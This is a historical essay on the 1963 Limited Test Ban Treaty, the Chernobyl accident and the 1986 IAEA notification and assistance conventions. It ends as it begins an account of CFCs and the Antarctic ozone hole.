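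American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but did not expect them to visit every one, since a reasonable chance of being caught might deter a cheat. In the early 1960s they usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough for about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies roughly 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, a single secret test would have a 20 percent chance of attracting a visit. For a series of five tests, the chance of at least one visit would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The chance for the same five tests would fall to 30 percent with seven inspections a year and 14 percent with three.

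Inspectors with good intelligence could do better than chance, so these figures are on the low side. They also depend on the number of unidentified tremors. With only 35 a year, seven inspections would be as good as 20 with 100 tremors. A mistake in counting earthquakes therefore directly affected how many inspections the Americans thought they needed.

Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. They had some reason to, because Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev had also boasted about missiles he did not have, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

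### Three inspections or seven

Since late 1961 the Soviet Union had refused all inspections. On 19 December 1962, seven weeks after the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three a year. He believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. Khrushchev answered in January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had offered them only to get an agreement.

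By spring the gap had narrowed. In a joint letter of 15 April 1963, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, put the Western demand at seven inspections a year and the Soviet offer at three. They suggested a quota covering several years, which each side could use as needed. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), put the quota at 30 over seven years. Burr and Montford add that Kennedy was willing to consider six a year, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. They could not agree on that either. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the procedures, and the Western governments wanted the reverse.

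A complete ban probably faced more obstacles than the disagreement over two or three inspections a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, disliked a complete ban however many inspections it allowed, and Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Khrushchev also soon withdrew his offer of three inspections.

### From a full ban to a partial one

In their April letter Kennedy and Macmillan had also offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted, and Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an end to the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let newspapers print it. According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev later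 told the American envoy that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but said he would now accept a ban that left out underground tests. He had rejected such a ban for years. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev had called it "deceptive to the world". Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed one again in September 1961, and in August 1962 their governments had presented a draft treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans.

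The change removed the main obstacle, because explosions in the open air could be detected without visiting Soviet territory. The Joint Chiefs had opposed any complete ban without adequate inspection, but in July, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, they accepted that the inspection requirement was "no longer applicable" if underground testing remained legal.

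Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American delegation, and Lord Hailsham led the British. Harriman described their first meeting with Khrushchev, on 15 July, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev began by ruling out even a single inspection. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no wish to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev said the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

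Harriman saw no point in a long argument and agreed to discuss the partial ban. Each side handed over a draft. The Western one was the text of August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, so the treaty, like the hotline, drew on a proposal that already existed. The negotiators still had to deal with France, which had nuclear weapons but was not at the talks, and with Khrushchev's wish for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. Khrushchev agreed to drop a reference to France from the text and did not insist on the pact. The Western draft had allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but the final text banned these too in the three environments. The negotiators finished on 25 July, after ten days.

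According to FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty bans nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspectors or monitoring agency, so each government relies on its own instruments. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

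### The price of the Senate vote

Kennedy still feared that the Senate would reject the treaty if the Joint Chiefs testified against it, so he won their support with a set of promises known as safeguards. The main ones, described in Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, were a "comprehensive and aggressive" programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Joint Chiefs also wanted better instruments for monitoring Soviet tests, and the United States was to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

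The safeguards helped win over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. It entered into force on 10 October. But to secure a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, Kennedy had promised extensive underground testing.

### What changed and what did not

The Arms Control Association has counted tests by year. The last column includes British, French and Chinese tests.

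| Year | United States | Soviet Union | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 60 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 58 |

The informal moratorium stopped all American and Soviet testing for two years, which the treaty never did. Testing fell after 1962, but that year's total was unusually high because both countries were catching up after the moratorium and may have expected another halt. In 1964, the first full year under the treaty, there were more tests than in 1957.

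After the treaty, almost all nuclear tests were underground. By 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, the United States had carried out 815 tests underground and 217 in the atmosphere or under water, and the Soviet Union 496 and 219. France and China did not sign the treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

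The amount of strontium-90 fallout reaching the ground each year peaked in 1963 and fell sharply within a few years, as debris in the upper atmosphere came down and the three signatories added almost nothing to it. The strontium-90 already in soil and bones remained for much longer, because it takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Carbon-14, which the explosions also produced, had reached about twice its natural level in the air of the northern hemisphere by the mid-1960s. It has declined ever since, mostly because the oceans and plants absorbed it. The treaty was responsible for much of the drop in fallout, although the 1958 moratorium had shown that governments could stop atmospheric tests without a treaty.

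The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, which the treaty forbids. State Department officials thought the Soviet Union had committed "technical violations". But both governments had leaks to explain and did not want to lose the treaty over them, so they kept quiet in public under what amounted to a gentlemen's agreement.

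The treaty did not slow the growth of the arsenals. The United States had about 28,000 warheads in 1963 and peaked at just over 31,000 four years later. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Khrushchev had expected this, telling Harriman at their first meeting that both countries had tested enough to go on building weapons and that the arms race would continue.

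### Did the missile crisis cause the treaty?

The best evidence that the crisis helped cause the treaty comes from Khrushchev's letters. On 27 October 1962, while the missiles were still in Cuba, he wrote to Kennedy that a settlement could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests", a line quoted in *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* (2017). In the December letter, he offered the inspections he had refused for a year and wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests.

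The treaty resulted from Khrushchev's acceptance of a partial ban, not from that concession. His December 1962 offer of three inspections repeated one he had made at Vienna in June 1961, and he abandoned it again seven months later. He rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. Western governments had been offering one since before the crisis, so an explanation of the treaty has to account for why Khrushchev changed his mind that summer.

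Fear of fallout cannot explain the treaty's timing on its own. It had been strong since the mid-1950s, and it did not prevent the record number of tests in 1962. American opinion was also less settled than the treaty's later popularity suggests. A Gallup poll in July 1961 found a two-to-one majority in favour of testing. Fear of fallout does help explain why the two sides could settle for a partial ban, since ending atmospheric tests would satisfy most protesters. Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would reassure the public about contamination, which he called "a big thing indeed".

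China fits the timing better. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a test ban would pressure China to stop its nuclear programme, or at least isolate the country, and they even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the programme. Khrushchev would not discuss this. When Harriman asked him about China on 15 July, he looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa.

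Khrushchev had his own quarrel with China, over who should lead the communist world. In July 1963, at about the same time as Harriman's visit, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping held talks with the Soviet leadership in Moscow that went badly. On 18 July Harriman reported a theory, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing on a highly emotional subject. This is an American diplomat's inference, not a Soviet record of the decision, but it explains why Khrushchev might suddenly value a treaty that many countries could join quickly, and why he no longer wanted to wait for a complete ban.

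The historian Marc Trachtenberg puts Germany at the centre instead. In his view, the treaty was the one formal part of a wider, mostly unspoken settlement in 1963, in which the two superpowers accepted the division of Germany, the freedom of West Berlin, an American military presence in Europe and a West Germany without nuclear weapons. Lahti, in a University of Potsdam dissertation on American non-proliferation policy, compared this thesis with the diplomatic records and found it exaggerated. Some American officials were interested in a broad settlement, but Soviet negotiators refused to connect the proposed non-aggression pact with access to Berlin, and West Germany's nuclear status remained in dispute for years. A test ban also does not stop a country from building a bomb, since Israel signed the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons anyway.

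West German leaders disliked the treaty. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that they feared it would raise the standing of East Germany, which could also sign. But their unease does not show that Germany was the reason for the treaty, and Lahti's reading that China mattered more seems better supported.

By 1963 the treaty also required little of either country, because both had completed large test series in 1961 and 1962 and could continue testing underground. Neither side had to trust the other much, since each could detect a violation in the atmosphere and resume its own tests.

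The missile crisis probably still mattered, because it persuaded both leaders to make a test ban a high priority and started the correspondence that led to the Moscow talks. Khrushchev had also eased the pressure on Berlin that had helped to end the moratorium in 1961. Without the crisis, a treaty by August 1963 looks less likely but far from impossible, since the draft existed and the quarrel with China was getting worse regardless.

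### A first step or a substitute

Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step", and its admirers cite the agreements that followed. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. Kimball and Boese regard the test ban as a precedent for later treaties, and Lahti credits it with establishing American-Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons.

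The precedent of the test ban may have made talks on the NPT easier to begin, but it did not settle their central problem. McDonnell's account shows that the hard part of the negotiations came after 1963. The United States was planning a joint nuclear force with its allies, and the Soviet Union feared this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. The two governments needed until 1966 to work out an arrangement both could accept.

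Critics think the treaty reduced the chances of a complete ban. Kimball and Boese, who otherwise admire it, write that it ended the most visible and most hated part of the arms race and so removed much of the public pressure to go further. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has not entered into force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* includes the argument that an early total ban could have prevented the hydrogen bomb and warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. By 1963 the hydrogen bomb was more than ten years old, so only the point about small warheads applies to the choice Kennedy faced.

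Defenders of the treaty can reply that no complete ban was available in 1963. In its history *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called one "impossible" that year because the two countries disagreed about verification. That is hard to dispute, since Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. Rejecting the partial ban would probably have meant more fallout for several years and still no complete ban.

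The critics have a stronger case about the years that followed. The safeguards that Kennedy promised to get the treaty through the Senate gave the armed services a lasting argument against ending underground tests. In 1977, when President Jimmy Carter's administration was considering a complete ban, the Joint Chiefs insisted on an aggressive underground programme and, Defense Department records show, cited the 1963 safeguards.

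## 1986 to 1994: Chernobyl and the duty to notify other states

Because radioactive debris drifts across borders, governments could monitor compliance with the 1963 ban on open-air nuclear tests from their own territory. In April 1986, such debris exposed the reactor accident at Chernobyl, which the Soviet government had kept quiet about. Five months later, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention and, on the same day, a second convention on emergency help.

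### Almost three days of silence

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a test at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April and released radioactive material for about ten days. On the afternoon of 27 April the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, where almost 50,000 people lived. They still made no announcement to the rest of the country or to foreign governments.

That day it rained in parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the southeast. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* recounts that at 7:30 the next morning, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm picked up radiation on an employee's shoes. The managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated about 800 people. But high readings soon came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland. By about 3:30 p.m., according to WISE's *Accident and immediate consequences*, the Swedes were sure that Forsmark was not the source.

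Sweden spent the day demanding information from Moscow. That evening Radio Moscow broadcast a statement from the official news agency, TASS, which was 44 words long according to the press reports in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. TASS admitted an accident at Chernobyl, mentioned casualties and announced a government commission, but did not say when the accident had happened or how much radioactivity had escaped.

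The Soviet civil defence organisation had wanted to warn people quickly, while the Communist Party and the KGB worried more about their own standing. A record translated by the National Security Archive shows that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, decided on 28 April to prepare a press announcement. It is unclear whether the Swedish enquiries prompted that decision. The next day, according to Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, members heard that the situation was "catastrophic", the reactor was practically destroyed, more than a hundred people were in hospital and the radioactive cloud was spreading. Another National Security Archive translation shows that the Politburo also approved separate messages for the leaders of capitalist and socialist countries.

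The wind carried fallout from Chernobyl to other countries, so the Soviet government could choose only how much to admit. Otherwise it might have stayed silent much longer. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. That fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

### A draft from the year before

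The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Soviet Union and the United States had both belonged to it since 1957, so nobody had to set up a forum or agree on a host.

By 1986 the IAEA had been working on nuclear emergencies for more than twenty years, with modest results. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) reported that the agency had signed an emergency assistance agreement with the Nordic countries in 1963 and sent model agreements to its members in 1967, but that no other members had concluded one with the agency since. Several European neighbours had made their own arrangements. France, for example, had promised Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981 that it would report any event with radiological effects across the border, except for military secrets. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the US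 government for Congress, reported that 44 of 56 countries had said they might need outside help in a major radiation accident.

In May 1984 experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met to work out when a state should warn its neighbours. The IAEA published their advice in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The 1986 convention on early notification uses the guidelines' central definition almost word for word but leaves out several of their more demanding parts.

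| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary advice to neighbouring states | Binding on the states that join |
| What to report | A release that may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording |
| Practical trigger | Local authorities are on alert and the emergency planning zone reaches over the border | None |
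| Contact points | On duty day and night, with frequent tests of the lines | On duty day and night, with no tests required |
| Joint plans and exercises | Recommended | Left to separate agreements between states |

The practical trigger in the guidelines would not have helped Sweden, which was 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl and beyond the reach of any emergency planning zone. The drafters had good reason to replace that trigger, but they did not choose anything as definite.

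The work went quickly because there was already a draft to start from. On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for two conventions based on the existing guidelines. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, and a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September. The Early Notification Convention came into force on 27 October, as only three states had to consent to be bound by it.

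The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records the experts' final meeting, at which the American negotiator recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and that the agency had since published its guidelines. He said the international community had not been ready for conventions until the previous few months. He had an interest in showing American foresight, but the dates support him. The agency settled for voluntary advice in 1985, then wrote binding rules in four weeks in 1986 with many of the same members.

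### Why Gorbachev cooperated

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March 1985, did not speak publicly about the accident until a television address on 14 May. He complained bitterly about Western coverage but called for an international system of prompt warning after nuclear accidents. The Soviet expert in Vienna later described the two conventions as first steps towards the system Gorbachev had proposed.

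Gorbachev had several reasons to take this position. Secrecy had already failed, and it had damaged him at a time when he was promising greater openness. Supporting a convention let him talk about future accidents instead of the last one. He also used the speech to extend a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests and to press the United States to join it.

He also wanted to keep building reactors, as did many Western governments. Italy's expert told the drafters that nuclear energy had to become more acceptable to the public, and Indonesia's expert hoped the conventions would restore confidence in it. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the September session opened with a statement that nuclear power would remain an important source of energy. The rivals shared an interest in reassuring their own citizens. A promise to warn each other was a cheap way to do it, and the American and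 Brazilian experts both noted with approval that the conventions would not cost extra money.

### Legasov in Vienna

From 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign specialists at the IAEA. Their leader, the chemist Valery Legasov, spoke for about five hours and presented a report of several hundred pages. He described how the operators had switched off safety systems and run the reactor at low power, where it was unstable, before the power surged out of control. The amount of detail astonished his audience after months of evasive Soviet statements. Belgium's delegate told the IAEA session in September that the report had impressed his country.

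The report was less candid about the cause, putting most of the blame on the operators. In a 2020 text reposted on *Hidden Cold War History*, Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive writes that the Politburo had known since July that the reactor's design was also at fault. The shutdown rods had graphite sections, and pushing the rods into the core could briefly raise the power before lowering it. Other reactors of the same type were still running in the Soviet Union, and admitting the design flaw would have raised the question of whether to shut them down. An IAEA advisory group largely accepted the Soviet account in 1986, but its revised report in 1992 gave much more weight to the design.

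Legasov's report could not have shaped the draft of the Early Notification Convention, which experts had finished ten days before he spoke. It may still have made governments more willing to sign, because delegates could more easily defend an agreement with Moscow once Soviet scientists had answered questions for a week. But the August meeting also showed that a duty to supply information guarantees little, since a government can supply a great deal and still leave out what embarrasses it most.

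### When a state must notify

The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), has 17 short articles. Under article 1, the duty arises when three conditions hold:

- The accident involves one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
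- The release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The convention's list of facilities and activities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers reactors on submarines and in satellites. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board had scattered debris over northern Canada. Austria's expert pointed out that the convention covered every military nuclear facility and activity except weapons and weapons tests. Australia's expert called legal obligations of this kind unique.

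Article 2 requires the state to notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and then to send further information promptly. Article 5 lists what it must send, as far as it has the facts:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount and make-up of the release, and the height it reached
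- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- measurements of radiation in the environment
- the steps taken to protect people nearby

If Swedish officials had received such a message on 26 April, they could have warned farmers and tested milk before the rain fell, and staff at Forsmark would not have spent a morning searching their own plant for a leak. The TASS statement met almost none of these requirements.

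The problem is the third condition of article 1, which lets the state where the accident happened judge first whether the release could matter to any other state. Several experts objected at the final meeting. Italy's expert complained that a government could stay silent unless it believed both that the release would cross a border and that it would be significant on the other side. Switzerland's expert noted that European countries had applied quite different standards to the same fallout in 1986, so "significance" had no agreed meaning.

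Switzerland had proposed a simpler rule, under which a state would have to notify others whenever it took measures to protect its own population from radiation. The Dutch expert wanted something similar and said he would read article 1 as if it already contained such a rule. At Chernobyl, a reluctant official could have argued under article 1 on 26 April that nobody yet knew where the cloud was going. The Swiss rule would have required notification once Pripyat was evacuated, and Sweden would have heard the afternoon before the alarm at Forsmark.

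Such a rule was workable, since the European Community adopted one for its members in December 1987. It requires a member state to notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect the public. The larger group in Vienna, which included both superpowers and needed consensus, could not agree on such a rule.

### Nuclear weapons

Most of the experts wanted the convention to cover accidents with nuclear weapons as well, since fallout does equal harm whatever its source. Two of the five nuclear powers, including the United States, refused. The American negotiator argued that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to need detailed rules, and that national security was at stake. India's expert answered that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report.

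The argument went on until the last day. The American negotiator had instructions to oppose even an indirect mention of weapons, and did not receive permission to give way until the end. He said he felt that all sides had to compromise because the public urgently wanted the conventions. The negotiators settled on article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that article 1 does not cover.

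This adds almost nothing in law, because any state was already free to report an accident. It had somewhat more political value, because all five nuclear powers said publicly that they were willing to notify. Britain put its promise in writing when it signed. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which collects the signatories' declarations, records that India signed in reliance on a "solemn assurance" from all five, though nobody can enforce such an assurance. France's expert had also told the final meeting that, in his government's view, any state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security.

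### No penalty and no judge

The convention does not provide for inspectors, fines or compensation. A state that hides an accident breaks the agreement but faces no penalty under it, and any party can leave on a year's notice.

Under Article 11, if two parties cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state may declare that it does not accept this procedure, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so on the day they signed. The Soviet Union declared that a dispute could go to court only if every party to it agreed. Governments still use the exemption. Uzbekistan joined in April 2025 and opted out the following month, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

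Austria and Luxembourg regretted that the negotiators had avoided the question of who should pay for damage abroad. The Soviet Union did not have to pay, because no government brought a legal claim against it over Chernobyl. If the drafters had tried to settle liability in 1986, they would probably have lost Soviet support, and they would certainly not have finished in four weeks.

The lack of penalties also made the conventions easy to join. The Soviet Union applied both from the day it signed and ratified them in December 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993). The United States did not ratify them until September 1988. The notification convention now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

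### The Assistance Convention

The second convention covers help after a nuclear accident. A state that needs help can ask other parties or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical treatment, even if the accident began outside its territory. The parties it asks must answer promptly, but they may refuse. The state that receives help directs the work within its territory.

Most of the complaints were about money. A state that sends help can ask for its costs back, and unless a state opts out, the country receiving help is also responsible for most claims for damage the helpers cause. Luxembourg's expert found it unacceptable that a state could cause an accident, send help to a neighbour it had contaminated and then bill that neighbour. He thought his government was very unlikely to sign. The convention came into force in February 1987, and China, France and others opted out of parts of it.

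### WANO, the accident scale and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 conventions cover what a state must do after an accident but not how to run a reactor safely. The next steps dealt with prevention, and the companies and state enterprises that operated the plants took the first one.

In May 1989 nuclear plant operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modelled it on an institute that American power companies had set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Engineers from other operators visit a plant, watch its staff at work and report what they find to its management. The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for managers to show a plant's weaknesses to engineers from a rival country. It also means the public cannot tell whether managers have acted on the findings.

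In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western industrial countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). It rates events from 1 to 7, with Chernobyl at the top, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale gives officials and journalists a common way to describe how serious an event is. Its designers kept it separate from formal emergency arrangements, although it might have supplied the definite threshold that article 1 lacks. Ratings often come late and may change as facts emerge, so they would be poorly suited to triggering a warning to other states.

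In June 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with reactor safety itself and came into force in 1996. Cavoski (2013) describes its aims as protecting people from the hazards of nuclear installations, preventing accidents and limiting the damage if one happens. It applies only to civilian power plants on land. Each party writes a report on how it meets the convention's general requirements, the other parties read it and send questions, and all of them discuss the reports at a meeting. Kaiser, Henriques and Gil Martinez, writing for the IAEA, explain that these meetings take place every three years and that the requirements serve as international benchmarks. As in the 1986 conventions, there are no inspectors and no penalties, so a government that neglects its reactors risks little more than criticism from the other parties at the meeting.

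The Japan Economic Foundation lists the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety among the results of Chernobyl. That is fair, but the accident alone probably doesn't explain a convention adopted eight years later. The Soviet breakup in 1991 left old Soviet-designed reactors in poor new states with weak regulators. People already feared these reactors because of Chernobyl, but it took the breakup to make the problem urgent for Western governments. The breakup also removed the rival that would have resisted foreign questions about the reactors.

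### The duty in practice

It is hard to find a case since 1986 in which neighbours first learned of a dangerous release from a notification under the convention, partly because very few accidents have sent dangerous amounts of radioactivity across a border. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which television showed worldwide, IAEA experts criticised Japan for not applying the agency's emergency convention, according to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, an AFP report. They seem to have meant the Assistance Convention, judging from the report's description.

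A better test of the duty came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant still reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied an accident there, and no other government reported one. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government responsible for the release could have argued that it had no "radiological safety significance" abroad and that the duty to notify therefore never arose. The episode went much as critics of article 1 had feared, but it also showed that a sizeable release is still difficult to hide even when no government reports it.

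The war in Ukraine has made it unclear which state would have to report an accident at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, a problem the convention's drafters thought they had avoided. In 1986 the American negotiator welcomed the convention's unambiguous assignment of responsibility for reporting. Article 1 gives the duty to the state to which a facility belongs, or which has "jurisdiction or control" over those who run it. Russian forces seized the plant, which is legally Ukrainian, in March 2022. Both countries are parties to the convention, and after an accident each could argue that the other had the duty to report, or both could send contradictory reports.

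The convention is still useful. Every party has an office that must answer at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list of these offices up to date and holds regular exercises in which they practise sending alerts. Like the hourly tests of the Moscow-Washington hotline, the exercises keep the channel ready for a government that wants to use it. In 1986 a Soviet official who wanted to warn Sweden would have had to ask permission to break with normal practice. An official in that position can now cite a legal duty, and a colleague who prefers silence must explain why the country should break its commitment. How much difference that makes depends on what happens inside a frightened government in the first few hours, which outsiders seldom see.

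### Did Chernobyl change Gorbachev's view of nuclear war?

A larger claim is that Chernobyl turned Gorbachev against nuclear weapons and so helped end the arms race. Gorbachev encouraged this reading. In a 2006 essay, he divided his time in office into the years before and after the accident, and compared the power of one heavy Soviet missile to a hundred Chernobyls.

The order of events counts against the strong version of the claim. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. That November, he and President Ronald Reagan jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". On 15 January 1986, more than three months before the accident, he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 and said he would accept inspections on Soviet soil. He may not have meant the proposal entirely seriously, but the ideas predated the accident.

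Two later Soviet concessions could be tied to the accident. In September 1986, the same month as the Vienna conventions, Moscow agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises in the European part of the Soviet Union. In December 1987 it signed a treaty to destroy all its medium-range missiles and allow inspectors at its bases. These were large changes, since Khrushchev had refused even one inspection a year in 1963. But Gorbachev had other reasons for them, including a failing economy and the wish to get American missiles out of Europe.

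The Politburo papers described in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show the leadership moving from cover-up to shock, and they make it plausible that the accident affected their thinking. Containing one burning reactor had taken the army, the hospitals and much of the government, and even a small nuclear war would have been far worse. Chernobyl most likely strengthened a conviction Gorbachev already held and helped him argue against generals and officials who wanted to keep things secret. It may also have led him to make some concessions sooner. Without a document in which he or a colleague connects a particular concession to the accident, the claim that it changed his mind rests mainly on his own recollection twenty years later.

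## 1974 to 1988: the ozone hole and the first Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that governments limited in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, had been building up in the air for decades before anyone measured their effect, whereas fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden within two days. Industry had used CFCs since the 1930s in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so for forty years nobody had reason to think they were dangerous.

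### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. About 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. There it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Even where the ozone layer is densest, a few thousand of every billion air molecules are ozone (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023, *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*).

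In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape into the air. Most gases break down or wash out in rain before they reach the stratosphere, but CFCs do neither. Molina and Rowland concluded that CFCs would slowly drift upwards until sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine. Two other American scientists had suggested a year earlier that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of no large source of it. The process has four steps:

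1. Winds carry the CFC into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl).
2. The chlorine atom reacts with ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and can react with another ozone molecule.

The chlorine comes out of each round unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The destruction stops when the chlorine combines with other gases to form hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Over most of the world, most of the chlorine is in these harmless forms.

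Antarctica is different because its winter stratosphere is so cold. Below about −78°C, thin clouds form in the ozone layer. The two harmless compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. Strong winds circling the pole keep this air from mixing with warmer air. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. These clouds last about five months a year over Antarctica, compared with one or two over the Arctic, so the Arctic loses less ozone.

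### The readings at Halley

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley, their station on the Antarctic coast, since the 1950s. They recorded it in Dobson units, which measure how thick the ozone overhead would be if it were all brought down to sea level, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Antarctic Ozone*. An average column of air holds 300 units, or 3 millimetres of pure ozone. In October 1983 the Halley readings fell below 200 units for the first time.

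By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Other estimates of the loss range from 30 to more than 40 percent, mostly because they compare different years. Jonathan Shanklin, who analysed the records, told an interviewer in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he first thought the decline might be a local oddity.

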